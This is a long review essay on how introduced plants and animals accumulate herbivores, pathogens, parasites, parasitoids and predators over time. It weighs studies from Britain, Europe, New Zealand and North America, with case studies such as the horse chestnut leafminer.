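In the 1970s, the ecologist Donald Strong argued that introduced plants gather enemies quickly and then stop, at a level that depends on the area they cover, so how long ago a plant arrived hardly matters. Part of his evidence came from a 1974 comparison of the insect pests of cacao in different countries. The crop had gained pests rapidly wherever farmers introduced it, and most of these pests were local insects that had moved onto it.

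Strong, McCoy and Rey (1977), in *Time and the Number of Herbivore Species*, then tested the idea on sugarcane in 51 regions for which they knew the date of introduction, the area under cultivation and the pests. The area predicted the number of pests, but time since introduction had no measurable effect. They concluded that the number of pests levels off within a few hundred years at most, and that ecologists should give up the "time hypothesis" for communities of parasites.

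Strong had already reached the same conclusion in 1974 about the insects on British trees, and in 1975 he and Levin extended it to fungi. *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management* (Kowalski, Bacon and colleagues, 2015) summarises their result as equal numbers of fungal parasites on introduced and native trees 300 years after introduction.

Blaustein, Kuris and Alio (1983), in *Pest and Parasite Species-Richness Problems*, reanalyzed the data on tree insects and got the opposite answer. Strong had mixed single species with whole genera. For example, he had counted the insects on Britain's 18 willow species together and added up the willows' ranges, which gave them an area more than three times that of Great Britain. The introduced trees were all single species, so the comparison was uneven.

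Blaustein and colleagues compared only single species, which left 11 native trees and seven introduced ones. Ten of the 11 natives had more insect species than expected for an introduced tree with the same range. The exception was holly, which had only seven despite its wide range. The pairs below, picked from the data because their ranges are roughly similar, show the size of the difference.

| Introduced tree | Range (km²) | Insect species | Native tree | Range (km²) | Insect species |
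|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore | 315,000 | 15 | Ash | 318,200 | 41 |
| Horse chestnut | 169,400 | 4 | Common maple | 126,800 | 26 |
| Sweet chestnut | 98,500 | 5 | Hornbeam | 68,300 | 28 |

The introduced trees had been in Britain for 300 to 1,900 years, so this evidence suggests that even several centuries are not enough. But seven species is a very small sample, and trees differ in many ways besides how long they have been in Britain.

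Later work mostly supports a role for time, though a secondary one. *The number of species of insects associated with British trees* (Kennedy, Southwood and Grafen) updated the insect lists for 28 tree species or genera. It found that the length of time a tree had been present in Britain helped to predict its number of insect species, alongside the tree's abundance, height, leaf length and other factors. The analysis included native trees, so part of this effect relates to the thousands of years since the last ice age. *Species richness and resource availability* (Kelly and Southwood, 1999) found that a tree's abundance predicts its number of insect species much better than its range does.

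The most direct test for introduced plants in the wild is a German study of 103 introduced trees and shrubs, *Species richness of herbivores on exotic host plants increases with time* (Brändle, Kühn and colleagues, 2008). Plants introduced earlier had more species of leaf-chewing caterpillars and of leafhoppers and related sap-suckers. For the caterpillars, the effect remained after the researchers accounted for the plants' range size, growth form, origin and the presence of native relatives. They took this as some evidence that insect communities on introduced plants, in contrast to those on crops, are still gaining species after a few hundred years.

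Blaustein and colleagues accepted that Strong was right about crops. Farmers grow crops densely over large areas, which gives local insects many chances to find them, and the insects that move onto sugarcane may mostly be generalists that can do so without evolving. If farm use had a fivefold effect here too, as Mitchell and colleagues found for pathogens, a crop would get close to its limit much sooner. Lists of pests also leave out insects that do no noticeable harm, so they would not show a crop slowly gaining harmless specialists over the centuries.

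But dense planting does not always bring many enemies. Blaustein and colleagues give the example of Monterey pine, which had about 8,000 hectares of native forest in California. After more than 100 years of planting, its plantations covered 480,000 hectares in Australia and 740,000 in New Zealand. In California, 146 insect species fed on the tree, but the plantations stayed relatively free of pests, with only occasional local outbreaks.

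After only about a century in Oregon, an introduced hawthorn had about as many insect species as the native hawthorn beside it. Most of these insects were generalists, but most of the native hawthorn's specialists had also been found on the introduced one. Two gall midges, which are among the most specialised, remained almost entirely on the native.

The hawthorn grew next to a close relative, while the pines had no native pine nearby. *The Biogeography of Herbivorous Arthropods* (1983), which compared seven tropical crops, proposed that close relatives and the size of the local insect pool, as well as a crop's range, affect how many species the crop gains. Schulte and colleagues found no significant effect of relatives across Europe. They note that they counted a plant as having a native relative even if the two barely overlap, which would hide a local effect like the one in Oregon.

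### Arrivals in New Zealand, year by year

All of these studies infer a history by comparing plants of different ages at one moment. New Zealand has something closer to a direct record, because for more than 130 years its pathologists have noted which fungi they find on which plants.

Even these records need correcting, because a fungus can live in a country for decades before anyone notices it. If five new fungi arrive each year and pathologists find a tenth of the undiscovered ones annually, the number of undiscovered fungi will settle at 50, with five discoveries a year. If the pathologists then double their efforts and find a fifth, discoveries jump to ten, although arrivals have not changed. *Temporary enemy release* (Duncan, Sikes and colleagues, 2014) therefore modelled arrival and discovery separately, using the number of records in each year as a measure of effort.

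The study used more than 13,000 records covering over 1,000 introduced plants and over 1,000 introduced fungi. The corrected number of fungal species arriving each year rose from about three in 1900 to 20 in 2010. For pathogens alone, it rose from 2.5 to 11. An estimated 200 more species, about half of them pathogens, had arrived undetected.

Rates varied so much between plants that the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Among 59 plants with at least 15 recorded fungi, the slowest gained one fungal species every 20 years and the fastest gained more than one a year.

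Sikes, Bufford and colleagues (2018), in *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens*, looked at 131 crops, pasture plants, fruit trees and forestry trees introduced to New Zealand. Between 1881 and 2012, pathologists recorded 466 fungal pathogens in the country for the first time on one of these plants. The arrival rate rose with import volume until about 1980, then levelled off even though imports kept growing.

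Sikes and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened because New Zealand was running out of new pathogens to receive. Seven of the ten plants with the most pathogens there still had fewer than 40 per cent of those recorded on the same species worldwide. Farmers and foresters had grown many of these plants across the country for a century or more, so by Strong's argument they should have gathered a much larger share.

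They think better border controls are the more likely reason. Arrivals on crops and pasture plants began to fall around the 1960s and 1970s, after New Zealand had expanded plant quarantine and joined an international seed certification scheme. Arrivals on fruit trees and forestry trees, which had less of this protection, kept increasing. The timing fits this explanation, although farming changed in many other ways in those decades.

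Insects also accumulate at different rates in different places. New Zealand has gained about 0.85 introduced aphid species a year and Hawaii 0.82, but New Caledonia only 0.20, according to *New data on the aphid (Hemiptera, Aphididae) fauna of New Caledonia*. New Caledonia's rate is probably low mainly because it was away from the major trade routes until recently.

How fast old enemies catch up therefore depends partly on shipping and quarantine, and it has changed over time. As a result, comparing old and recent arrivals can give a misleading estimate of the current rate. In an invented example, each plant gains one pathogen per century before 1900 and five per century afterwards. By 2003, a plant introduced in 1603 would have about eight pathogens and one introduced in 1963 would have two. The difference of six over 360 years suggests a rate of 1.7 pathogens per century, about a third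 of the current rate. The estimate is too low because both plants were exposed after 1963, so the difference between them reflects only the years from 1603 to 1963, most of which were before the rate rose.

If trade has had a similar effect in Europe and North America, plants introduced today may gain their old enemies faster than the studies of past arrivals suggest, though stricter quarantine would have the opposite effect.

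### Other ways the comparisons can mislead

Some plants and places have been studied more than others, and it is hard to correct for this fully. *Biological invasions*, a global assessment, notes that one international database lists 180 introduced fungi for New Zealand while a national one lists more than 2,000. Mitchell and colleagues counted publications, which helps, but a plant may have hundreds of publications about its chemistry and none about its diseases. In their comparison with the home range, some of the missing 60 per cent may already be in America if European pathologists have looked harder than American ones in ways that the publication counts do not reflect.

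Uncertain introduction dates have a more predictable effect. If the errors are unrelated to the true dates, they flatten the slope:

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true dates and E is the variance of the errors. If the true dates have a standard deviation of 100 years and the errors have one of 50, the measured slope is 10,000 / 12,500, or 80 per cent, of the true slope. A measured gain of 38 per cent per century would then mean a real gain of about 50 per cent. First records are always late, but this matters little because a delay that is the same for every plant doesn't change the slope. Only differences in delay between plants flatten it.

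If more of the early arrivals than the later ones were crops and pasture plants, the early arrivals would have more pathogens for that reason alone. Mitchell and colleagues could rule out this explanation because farm use was unrelated to residence time in their sample. Schulte and colleagues did not include farm use in their model, so some of the effect they attribute to time may be an effect of farming.

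The hardest bias to measure comes from introduced plants that died out. A plant that a local disease wiped out in 1750 is missing from every list, and the old arrivals that remain may be the ones that resist disease well. That would make the gain in enemies over time look smaller than it is.

Vlk, Odriozola and colleagues (2026), in *From pathogens to partners*, may have seen something like this in Czech chateau parks, where the soil under trees with longer residence times had proportionally fewer plant pathogens. They suggest that trees without helpful root fungi may have died or been removed by gardeners, leaving mainly trees with good fungal support in the oldest plantings. Failures could also bias the comparison the other way, because plants that stayed rare and then vanished probably had few enemies, and losing them from the record makes the old arrivals seem to have more.

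### Fitting the estimates together

| | Hosts | Enemies counted | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | Sugarcane in 51 regions | Insect and mite pests | Regions with other introduction dates | No measurable effect of time |
| Blaustein and colleagues | 7 introduced trees in Britain | Insects | Native trees with similar ranges | Still behind after 300 to 1,900 years |
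| Brändle and colleagues | 103 woody plants in Germany | Caterpillars and sap-suckers | Other introduced plants | Caterpillars still increasing after a few centuries |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 124 European plants in the United States | Viruses and three groups of fungi | The same species at home | 60% fewer after 400 years |
| Schulte and colleagues | 942 introduced plants in Europe | Small herbivores and fungi | The average native plant | Level after 180 to 306 years |
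| Sikes and colleagues | 131 farmed plants in New Zealand | Fungal pathogens | Pathogens of the same species worldwide | Under 40% for seven of the ten richest |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of standard. After two or three centuries, an introduced plant can have as many pathogens as the average native neighbour and still have less than half as many as it has at home, because many introduced plants are widespread crops and weeds with many enemies in their native range. The worldwide list that Sikes and colleagues used is an even higher standard, since no single country is likely to have every pathogen on it.

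The results also depend on which enemies a study counts. Generalists can move onto a plant within its first decades, and a widespread crop may gain nearly all of the local ones before researchers start counting. Rusts and powdery mildews tend to be more specialized. Mitchell and colleagues counted only these two groups, plus smuts and viruses, which may be one reason their plants were so far behind.

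The British insect data are harder to reconcile with the European data. Schulte and colleagues estimate that introduced woody plants catch up with the average native after 180 years, but sycamore and sweet chestnut were still far behind in Britain after much longer. The British comparison matched trees by range, and its insect lists included free-feeding caterpillars, which the European database leaves out. Its native trees were also common species with unusually rich faunas, such as ash with 41 insects. The average native woody plant in the European database has about six microherbivores, so an introduced plant would catch up with it much sooner than with an ash.

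A fair estimate is that a common, well-studied introduced plant takes two to three centuries to gather as many enemies as its average native neighbour. It probably takes 600 to 1,000 years or more to gather as many as it has at home, unless trade brings the old enemies over faster than it used to. Neither estimate covers the kinds of enemies. Among introduced plants that had caught up, Schulte and colleagues found no clear shift towards specialist enemies on the older arrivals.

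## How fast do introduced animals gather parasites, parasitoids and predators?

Introduced animals lose and gain enemies much as plants do, but fewer researchers have tracked the gain over time. Most of the evidence is about how many parasites these animals have rather than how quickly they acquired them.

In 2003, Torchin and colleagues compared the parasites of 26 species of molluscs, crustaceans, fishes, birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles in their native and introduced ranges. *Parasites, pathogens, and invasions by plants and animals* (Torchin and Mitchell, 2004) reports that a native population had 16 parasite species on average, mostly worms, and that only three of these came with the animals to the new range. Torchin estimated that they gained about four new parasites there, according to Innovations Report's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species*. An average introduced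 population therefore had about seven parasite species, more than half of them new to it.

The black rat had kept 38 per cent of its home parasites, about twice the average. Torchin and Mitchell think this may be because people introduced it repeatedly. Each new batch of rats could bring more parasites, which would then have a larger host population to infect.

We can infer little about speed from these averages. If the four new parasites took 40 years to arrive, the animals gain one a decade and need another 90 years to get back to 16. If they took 200 years, the animals need another 450. If all four arrived in the first decade and no more followed, the animals will never get back to 16.

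Comparing populations of one species that arrived at different times is more informative. The European green crab has invaded several coasts, and Torchin and Mitchell found that time since introduction explained 83 per cent of the variation in how many parasite species its introduced populations had. But they compared only five populations, so one unusual population could have changed the result a lot.

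Two Atlantic snails on the Pacific coast of North America show a similar pattern. One arrived with oysters in the early 1900s, and the other arrived in the 1990s through the trade in live seafood and bait. The later arrival has escaped about 1.8 times as many parasitic flukes as the earlier one. This may be because it has been there for less time, but the oyster shipments may also have brought more infected snails.

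### Parasitoids on introduced insects

In 1993, Cornell and Hawkins compared 87 sets of parasitoids that attack introduced plant-eating insects with the parasitoids that attack the same insects in their native range. In their introduced range, the insects generally had lower rates of parasitoid attack, fewer parasitoid species and a higher share of generalists among those species.

The number of parasitoid species attacking an introduced insect tended to rise over the first 150 years, but only weakly, and the ratio of generalists to specialists did not change. For example, an insect that started with six generalists and two specialists might end up with nine and three. If specialists were just slow to adapt, their share should have grown over that time. The soapberry bug adapted to a new host in about 100 generations, and even a wasp with one generation a year would have 150 generations in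 150 years. Something other than time, such as a lack of suitable local specialists, probably limits how many specialists attack the insect.

It is also hard to predict which parasitoids will take up a new host. Hawkins and Marino studied the reverse case, in which the parasitoid is the newcomer, in *The colonization of native phytophagous insects in North America by exotic parasitoids*. Of 313 parasitoid species released against pests, about 50 (16 per cent) had been recorded on native insects. None of the factors they tested helped much in predicting which ones.

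A parasitoid can also attack an introduced species without benefiting much. The wasp *Dinocampus coccinellae* lays its eggs in ladybirds. In North America, its young are about as common inside the introduced harlequin ladybird as inside a native species, but fewer of those in the harlequin survive to emerge as adults. Counting only the young inside ladybirds would overstate how well the wasp does in its new host.

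### The horse chestnut leafminer

A small moth, *Cameraria ohridella*, is one of the most closely watched cases. Its caterpillars tunnel inside horse chestnut leaves and can turn whole trees brown by midsummer. Biologists first recorded it near Lake Ohrid in the Balkans in 1985. It reached London in 2002, Kaliningrad in 2003 and Moscow in 2005.

The moth's earlier history is disputed. Bogoutdinova, Savenko and colleagues (2026), in *Native Entomophages in the Regulation Cameraria ohridella Deschka & Dimic Populations*, write that old pressed leaves show no sign of it before the last decades of the twentieth century. But *The role of geography and host abundance in the distribution of parasitoids* cites DNA from such specimens that puts it in Europe by 1879. The DNA is the stronger evidence, so the moth may have lived among Balkan wasps for a century before anyone noticed it. Its residence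 time is much more certain in places it reached later, such as Britain.

Native wasps quickly began to parasitise the horse chestnut leafminer. In *Occurrence and phenology of parasitic Chalcidoidea on the horse chestnut leafminer*, Grabenweger and Lethmayer (1999) reared 15 parasitoid species from the moth, all generalists that are common on other European leafminers. By 2026, Bogoutdinova and colleagues counted at least 60 parasitoid species attacking it in Europe, but still found none that specialised on it.

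Some of that increase may not come from adaptation. Grabenweger, Kehrli and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal and spatial variations in the parasitoid complex*, distinguish two explanations. A moth meets different wasps as it spreads to new places, and the wasps in any one place may take different lengths of time to adjust to it. Either would raise the European total, so the rate of attack within a region is a better guide to whether local wasps are improving.

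Pocock and Evans (2014) measured this in *The Success of the Horse-Chestnut Leaf-Miner, Cameraria ohridella, in the UK*. In July 2010, volunteers across Britain, mostly schoolchildren, sealed infested leaves in plastic bags for two weeks, then counted the moths and wasps that came out. Wasps made up 1.6 per cent of the total where the moth had been present for three years and 5.9 per cent where it had been present for six.

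The wasps are less than a millimetre long, and children often mistook other things for them. An expert recounted some of the samples, and Pocock and Evans used the errors this revealed to correct the rest. The correction lowered the six-year figure by more than a third, but the corrected figures still rose with time.

In Pocock and Evans's statistical model, the ratio of wasps to moths grew by about 54 per cent a year. If that had continued, wasps would have made up more than 70 per cent of the insects emerging by the fifteenth year. But on the continent, attack rates had levelled off far below that, and Pocock and Evans expected the same in Britain. Damage to the trees reached its maximum within three or four years of the moth's arrival, when wasps were still attacking very few of the moths.

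The surveys that Bogoutdinova and colleagues collected show how low the rates have stayed.

| Place | Leafminers parasitised |
|---|---|
| London | 2.3% |
| Switzerland | always under 5% |
| Czech Republic, earlier survey | 1.0% |
| Czech Republic, later survey | 7.2% (from 1.9% to 20.5%) |
| Slovakia | 11.3% |
| Slovenia | 14.6% |
| Greece and Bulgaria, natural stands | 12.0% |
| Five Balkan countries, planted trees | 10.7% |
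| Russia | 12.0% to 33.6% |

The rise between the two Czech surveys may be real because they used the same basic method, although they covered different sites. The other rows are harder to compare. The wasps prefer older caterpillars and pupae, so a survey that opens the leaf mines early in the moth's development will find less parasitism than one that opens them later.

Parasitism rates can also fall. In Turin, they were 1.4, 1.8, 9.3, 14.7 and 5.4 per cent over five years. Someone who stopped measuring after the fourth year would have concluded that the wasps were rapidly catching up.

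The highest Russian figure comes from the southern city of Krasnodar in 2013, no more than ten years after the moth reached Russia. The moth's density there fell between 2010 and 2014, and Bogoutdinova and colleagues partly attribute the decline to the wasps. But the decline may also partly explain the high figure, because the same number of wasps will attack a larger share of a smaller moth population. For example, if the wasps around a park can attack 1,000 caterpillars, they can attack 20 per cent of a population of 5,000 but only 2 per cent of a population of 50,000.

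The wasp species have responded differently. Grabenweger, Augustin and colleagues (2005), in *Reasons for and effects of changes in the parasitoid complex*, report that the most common, *Minotetrastichus frontalis*, has stayed at the same low level for years. They infer that it comes across this moth by chance rather than searching for it in particular. *Pediobius saulius* has been killing a growing share of the pupae, and they think such changes could eventually have a real effect on the moth. At the time, though, the moth was still heavily attacking trees in places where it had been present for more than 20 years.

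The process seemed to be at an earlier stage in Britain. Pocock and Evans note that nearly all the wasps biologists had identified from the moth in Britain attack it before it pupates. They suggest that local generalists come first and that other wasps take longer to adapt to the moth or to follow it.

Poor timing is a likely reason for the slow progress. Many of the wasps spend the winter in fallen horse chestnut leaves and emerge in spring before the moth's caterpillars are old enough to attack, so they have to find other hosts. In one series of surveys, wasps attacked only 2.4, 2.9 and 3.1 per cent of the moth's overwintered generation in three successive years. Grabenweger (2004), in *Poor control of the horse chestnut leafminer, Cameraria ohridella*, argues that this also slows adaptation, because a wasp that is better than others at using the moth as a host gains nothing if there are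 no suitable caterpillars when she lays her eggs.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because parasitism in Switzerland did not rise in the moth's second generation, when caterpillars of suitable ages were available. Bogoutdinova and colleagues suggest a chemical or physiological barrier may be involved, and the caterpillars may get some protection from toxins in the leaves they eat. The wasps also attack one another. When *Minotetrastichus frontalis* finds a caterpillar that another wasp has already used up, it may lay its eggs on that wasp's young instead.

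People may be slowing the wasps down too. Many cities rake up fallen horse chestnut leaves in autumn to destroy the moth's pupae, which also destroys the wasps wintering in the leaves.

### Worms in British fish

Some introduced fish have been in Britain long enough to show how parasites accumulate over centuries. *Maximum local helminth parasite community richness in British freshwater fish* (Guégan and Kennedy, 1993) compared the parasitic worms of 25 native fish species with those of seven that people had introduced since about 1200.

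To limit the bias from uneven study, they counted the worm species in the richest single population they knew of for each fish, rather than using national lists. The pike, for example, had 37 worm species on the British list but only six in its richest population.

The introduced fish had about two worm species on average (range 0 to 8), while the native fish had about seven (range 3 to 16).

Range alone explained 46 per cent of the variation in worm numbers across the 32 species. Adding the time since each fish colonised Britain raised this to 62 per cent. Earlier researchers had attributed such differences to range, but range can't explain why the introduced goldfish and orfe had no worms, while two native whitefish with similarly small ranges had four and five.

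Guégan and Kennedy conclude that introduced fish have few worms because they have had less than 1,000 years to gather them, whereas the native fish came thousands of years earlier. But their measure of time has only three levels, and all seven introduced fish are on the lowest. The analysis therefore can't show whether these fish have few worms because they gain new ones slowly or because they lost old ones when they were introduced. That loss was probably severe, because people moved many of these fish as eggs.

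Among the seven fish, too, the earliest introductions did not have the most worm species. The rainbow trout had the most, with eight, and it comes from North America, so it cannot have been one of the medieval introductions. It shares British rivers with a native relative, the brown trout, which had 16. As with the South African plantation trees, having a native relative nearby may have mattered more than having been there longer.

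The book chapter *Parasites and Biological Invasions* describes a survey in Queensland, Australia, where three introduced species from the guppy family also had poorer parasite communities than 15 native fish with similar ways of life. They had picked up some local parasites, but not enough to replace those they had lost.

### Predators that try new prey

A predator that already eats many kinds of prey can add another within its own lifetime. Florida's snail kites adjusted to their new prey in less than a decade. The once-endangered Lake Erie watersnake has adapted to eating the round goby, an invasive fish from Europe. Ohio State University's *Invasive species as junk food for predators* partly attributes the snake's recovery to this new prey. Biologists first found the goby in the Great Lakes in 1990, so the change in diet took about two decades at most.

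Predators have also found the horse chestnut leafminer, but a quick response does not mean that they kill many of the moths. According to Bogoutdinova and colleagues, tits peck open the mines and eat the caterpillars, but in one study they took only 2 to 4 per cent of the moths. In an experiment, a bush cricket ate up to two-thirds of the caterpillars on a leaf in a day. It probably has little effect outdoors, because few of these crickets live on the trees and they eat many other things. A predatory mite that eats almost anything did not eat any of the moth's eggs, perhaps because it could not find them.

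Nor do predators always learn to eat the newcomer. Australia's black snakes responded to the cane toad by leaving it alone.

### Why some enemies respond sooner than others

The recorded gains differ greatly. The leafminer acquired 60 known parasitoid species in about 40 years, or 1.5 a year, while Britain's introduced fish have about two worm species each after up to eight centuries. Much of the difference arises because the leafminer's total combines records from 23 countries, whereas each fish's figure comes from a single population. The London survey of the leafminer found only about five kinds of wasp. But five in roughly two decades is still a much faster gain than in the fish, and faster than the gain in pathogens on European plants in the United States.

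Learning is the fastest route because it does not depend on genetic change. One snake that discovers it can catch gobies may eat them for the rest of its life, and every other snake around the lake could make the same discovery. Generalist wasps are nearly as quick because they can fly to the new host, and many already search the right sort of place. Some leafminer parasitoids seem to look for suitable trees rather than a particular insect, so they may come across any leafminer that lives there.

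Parasitic worms establish less easily, because many need two or three different hosts to complete their lives. A fluke may have to pass through a snail, a fish and a bird. If people move the fish to a new continent, the fluke can establish itself there only if a suitable snail and a suitable bird are present too. If the chance of finding each is one in three, the chance of finding both is one in nine. That is close to an estimate by Dobson and May, which Torchin and Mitchell cite, that parasites with simple life cycles are about ten times as likely to establish as those with complex ones.

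A worm already in the new region has the other hosts it needs, but it must still be able to infect the newcomer and survive inside it. If the newcomer has no close native relatives, the worm may have to evolve this ability, and selection for it is weak while the newcomer is rare. Specialised parasites may therefore take a century or more to accumulate, and the British fish suggest that even several centuries are not enough for some hosts.

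## Does the damage grow as the number of enemies grows?

Introduced species tend to gain enemies with time, quickly in some cases and very slowly in others. How much worse off this leaves them depends on how the enemies combine. In the simplest case, enemies attack independently and each destroys the same share, d, of whatever leaf the others have left. Then n enemies together destroy

damage = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

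If each enemy destroys 5 per cent of the leaf area that the others leave, six enemies destroy 26 per cent of the total and fifteen destroy 54 per cent. If pathogens combined in this way, the sixfold difference in pathogen numbers that Mitchell and colleagues found between old and recent arrivals in the United States would mean about five times as much damage to the older arrivals, which should be easy to detect.

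The evidence is unclear. Some researchers have found that enemies do more harm to species that arrived earlier, others have found no trend, and the largest analysis suggests that the harm falls over time and then rises.

### Evidence that release fades

The best-known evidence comes from *Are invaders moving targets?* (Hawkes, 2007), which combined published comparisons of the same species at home and abroad, and of introduced plants with native plants of the same genus. Release from both herbivores and pathogens was strong at first and disappeared over time. *The great escape* (Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues, 2023) summarises this result as stronger release in plants introduced less than 50 years ago than in those introduced 50 to 200 years ago, which suffered about as much herbivory as the same species at home. This is the analysis behind the 50-year figure that Dickie and colleagues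 cite.

Hawkes also grew native and introduced species of *Senecio*, the genus of ragworts and groundsels, together in a British garden. Fewer aphids and pathogens attacked the introduced species, even though some had been in Britain for more than 300 years. But release from enemies varied more from year to year in the older introductions than in recent ones, so a single-season study could have found either strong release or none.

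Enemies in the soil are harder to see, so researchers measure their effect on growth. Microbes build up around a plant's roots and stay in the soil, where they can help or harm the next plant. If a seedling reaches 10 grams in sterilised soil but only 7 grams in soil where its own species has grown, the soil feedback is negative. In *Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species*, Diez, Dickie and colleagues (2010) tested 12 species and found increasingly negative feedback in those that had been established in New Zealand for longer. Sheppard and colleagues dated the negative feedback to 100 to 300 years after invasion.

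The feedback was also more negative in widespread species and less negative in locally abundant ones. Diez and colleagues take this to mean that plants pick up harmful soil organisms as they spread, and that these organisms can then limit the plants locally. But soil feedback is a net effect, so it can become more negative because harmful microbes increase or because helpful ones decline. European clovers in New Zealand do not show the same trend. Researchers grew 11 species in soil from both regions and accounted for the helpful bacteria that live in clover roots. On average the clovers had escaped some harmful soil organisms, but species that had been in New Zealand longer had not lost more of that advantage.

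Damage to leaves depends a good deal on where a plant grows, so for *No release for the wicked*, Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015) grew 61 species in one abandoned farm field in Michigan. Of these, 25 were native, 25 were introduced but not invasive, and 11 were invasive. The team planted 540 seedlings in 2011 and 500 more in 2012. Late in each growing season from 2011 to 2013, they estimated how much insects had eaten of ten leaves on each plant and what share of its stems mammals had browsed.

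They reported in their published summary that damage increased with residence time and range size. The detailed results in *The Role of Biotic Interactions in Biological Invasions* (Schultheis 2015) are more mixed. Insects did more damage to species that had arrived earlier among the introduced plants that had not become invasive, but there was no such trend among the invasive ones. Mammals, if anything, browsed earlier arrivals less (P = 0.06). Residence time and range size were strongly correlated in these plants (r = 0.70), so Schultheis could not tell which mattered.

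The invasive plants had no obvious release from enemies that could have faded over time. In 2011 insects ate significantly more of their leaves than of the native plants' leaves, and in the next two years the difference was in the same direction but no longer significant. Six of the ten species with the most insect damage were invasive, compared with about two expected by chance. If insects attack invasive plants heavily from early on, the damage has less room to grow later. With only 11 invasive species, the study could also have missed a modest trend.

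A second experiment in Michigan, on 50 species, tested whether damage affected the plants' performance. Schultheis kept insects, mammals and fungal disease out of various plots over three years and measured survival, growth and flowering. Enemies reduced the performance of long-established plants more than that of recent arrivals. This is better evidence of a loss of enemy release than leaf damage alone, because it measures how much enemies harm the plant.

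### Evidence of no trend

Carpenter and Cappuccino looked for the same pattern in 2005. They compared 35 species and found no relationship between time since introduction and herbivory, according to Xirocostas and colleagues.

Xirocostas and colleagues then measured leaf damage on 16 European herbs at five sites in Europe and seven in Australia, where all 16 are introduced. They left out any species that Australia had released insects or diseases to control. One person made all 11,600 damage estimates, which checks against digital images found accurate to within 1 per cent. Plants in Europe had 6.55 times as much damage as the same species in Australia (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 14). All 16 species had more damage in Europe, but the difference was statistically significant for only eight.

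Release was not significantly related to residence time (P = 0.13) or range size (P = 0.66). Residence time explained about 16 per cent of the variation in release, but with 16 species it would have had to explain about a quarter to be significant. There could therefore be a moderate effect that the study was too small to confirm.

The plants had been in Australia for roughly 120 to 220 years, so the study could not have detected a loss of release in the first century. Even so, its result is hard to reconcile with Hawkes's. If herbivory usually returns to the home level within 50 to 200 years, most of these plants should have had nearly as much damage as at home, but on average they had less than a sixth as much.

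Both of these studies compared different species at one moment, whereas pressed plants record damage to the same species over time. *Testing enemy release of non-native plants across time and space* covers 2,224 Norwegian herbarium sheets, 690 from 10 introduced species and the rest from 16 native relatives. The researchers laid a grid of 25-millimetre squares over a photograph of each sheet and measured the share of leaf-bearing squares with chewing damage. They found no change over time (P = 0.604) and no overall difference between introduced and native species.

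The method seems able to detect fairly large differences. On sheets collected since 2000, the predicted share of chewed squares fell by about half from the southernmost to the northernmost latitudes, for both introduced and native plants. A similarly strong trend over time would probably have shown up. But a square with one small hole counts the same as a square with most of its leaf missing, so the method could miss insects taking larger bites from the same places.

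All 10 introduced species had reached Norway by the 1880s, some by the 1820s, and few sheets survive from before 1900, so chewing may have increased during the decades that the sheets barely cover. Most of the species also came from elsewhere in Europe, and the researchers deliberately chose plants with close native relatives, so Norwegian insects may have recognised them as food almost at once.

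Beaulieu and colleagues (2019), whom the Norwegian researchers cite, found a different pattern in a larger set of specimens from a single species. They examined more than 1,300 specimens of purple loosestrife, a European wetland plant that has invaded Canada, and saw chewing damage increase gradually. A sample that large can reveal a slow change that would be missed with 90 specimens or fewer. But more damage on one introduced plant does not necessarily mean it is losing its release from enemies, since herbivory on native plants has also increased over the last century.

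### A fall, then a rise?

The largest analysis so far, by Sheppard and colleagues, combined 240 experiments in which introduced plants grew with and without some form of resistance from the native community. The plants had a much wider range of residence times, from 6 to 523 years, with a median of 140.

On average, native communities reduced the performance of introduced plants by 0.77 standard deviations. This is a substantial effect, but much of it is not caused by enemies.

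| What the experiments tested | Experiments | Measurements | Effect on introduced plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with native plants | 116 | 688 | Strongest reduction |
| Herbivores and pathogens above ground | 90 | 391 | Second strongest reduction |
| High against low diversity of native plants | 48 | 216 | Reduction, except in survival |
| Herbivores and pathogens in the soil | 35 | 173 | No consistent effect |

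More than 60 per cent of the measurements are in the two rows on competition and plant diversity. Even the row for above-ground enemies mostly covers animals, because very few experiments tested leaf diseases.

To look for a change over time, Sheppard and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

effect = a + b × t + c × t²

where t is residence time. The squared term allows the line to bend once. The fitted curve shows resistance weakening at first and strengthening again after about 200 years, and their mathematical model of invaders and native enemies can produce a similar pattern.

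The statistical support for the bend is weak. A model with the squared term fitted better than one without it at P = 0.048, just inside the conventional limit of 0.05, but a direct test of the squared term gave P = 0.051, just outside it. Residence time was also one of seven characteristics tested in separate models. If none of the seven mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one passing by chance. However, residence time was among the questions the study set out to answer, which counts in favour of the result.

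The later part of the curve is also the least certain. The median time since introduction is 140 years, so well over half of the data come from before the supposed turning point. About a quarter of the measurements had no introduction date and could not contribute. A curve with a squared term has to turn somewhere, so the fitted line could show a recovery even if resistance fell for a century and then stayed level.

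Sheppard and colleagues found no sign that the effect of residence time differed between competition and enemies. But each group may have too few old arrivals to reveal a difference, so this does not show that damage from enemies follows the curve. Native plants could be getting better at competing with old invaders while herbivores do no more harm than before.

The lack of a consistent soil effect may not contradict the trend that Diez and colleagues found in New Zealand, because it could come from the design of the experiments. Many of them compare live soil with sterilised soil, and sterilising kills the fungi and bacteria that help plants as well as those that cause disease. If pathogens reduce a seedling's growth by 3 grams and helpful fungi add 3 grams, the seedling will weigh the same in both soils even though it has many enemies. An average near zero across many species is also compatible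 with an effect that is positive in recent arrivals and negative in older ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because researchers measured different enemies. Mitchell and colleagues counted pathogens, whereas Xirocostas and the Norwegian team focused on herbivores, and the Norwegian analysis used only chewing damage. Generalists probably do much of the chewing, and they can attack a new plant immediately, so chewing damage may reach its normal level before anyone measures it. A plant could then gain specialised diseases for centuries with little change in chewing damage.

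The Norwegian researchers also recorded visible fungal damage, though they did not include it in their statistical analysis. The share of sheets with such damage rose from 22 per cent before 1920 to 32 per cent after 2000 among introduced species, and from 24 to 38 per cent among native species. Because the share rose among native species too, something other than the loss of enemy release, such as a change in climate or in how people collected plants, must explain at least part of the rise among introduced species.

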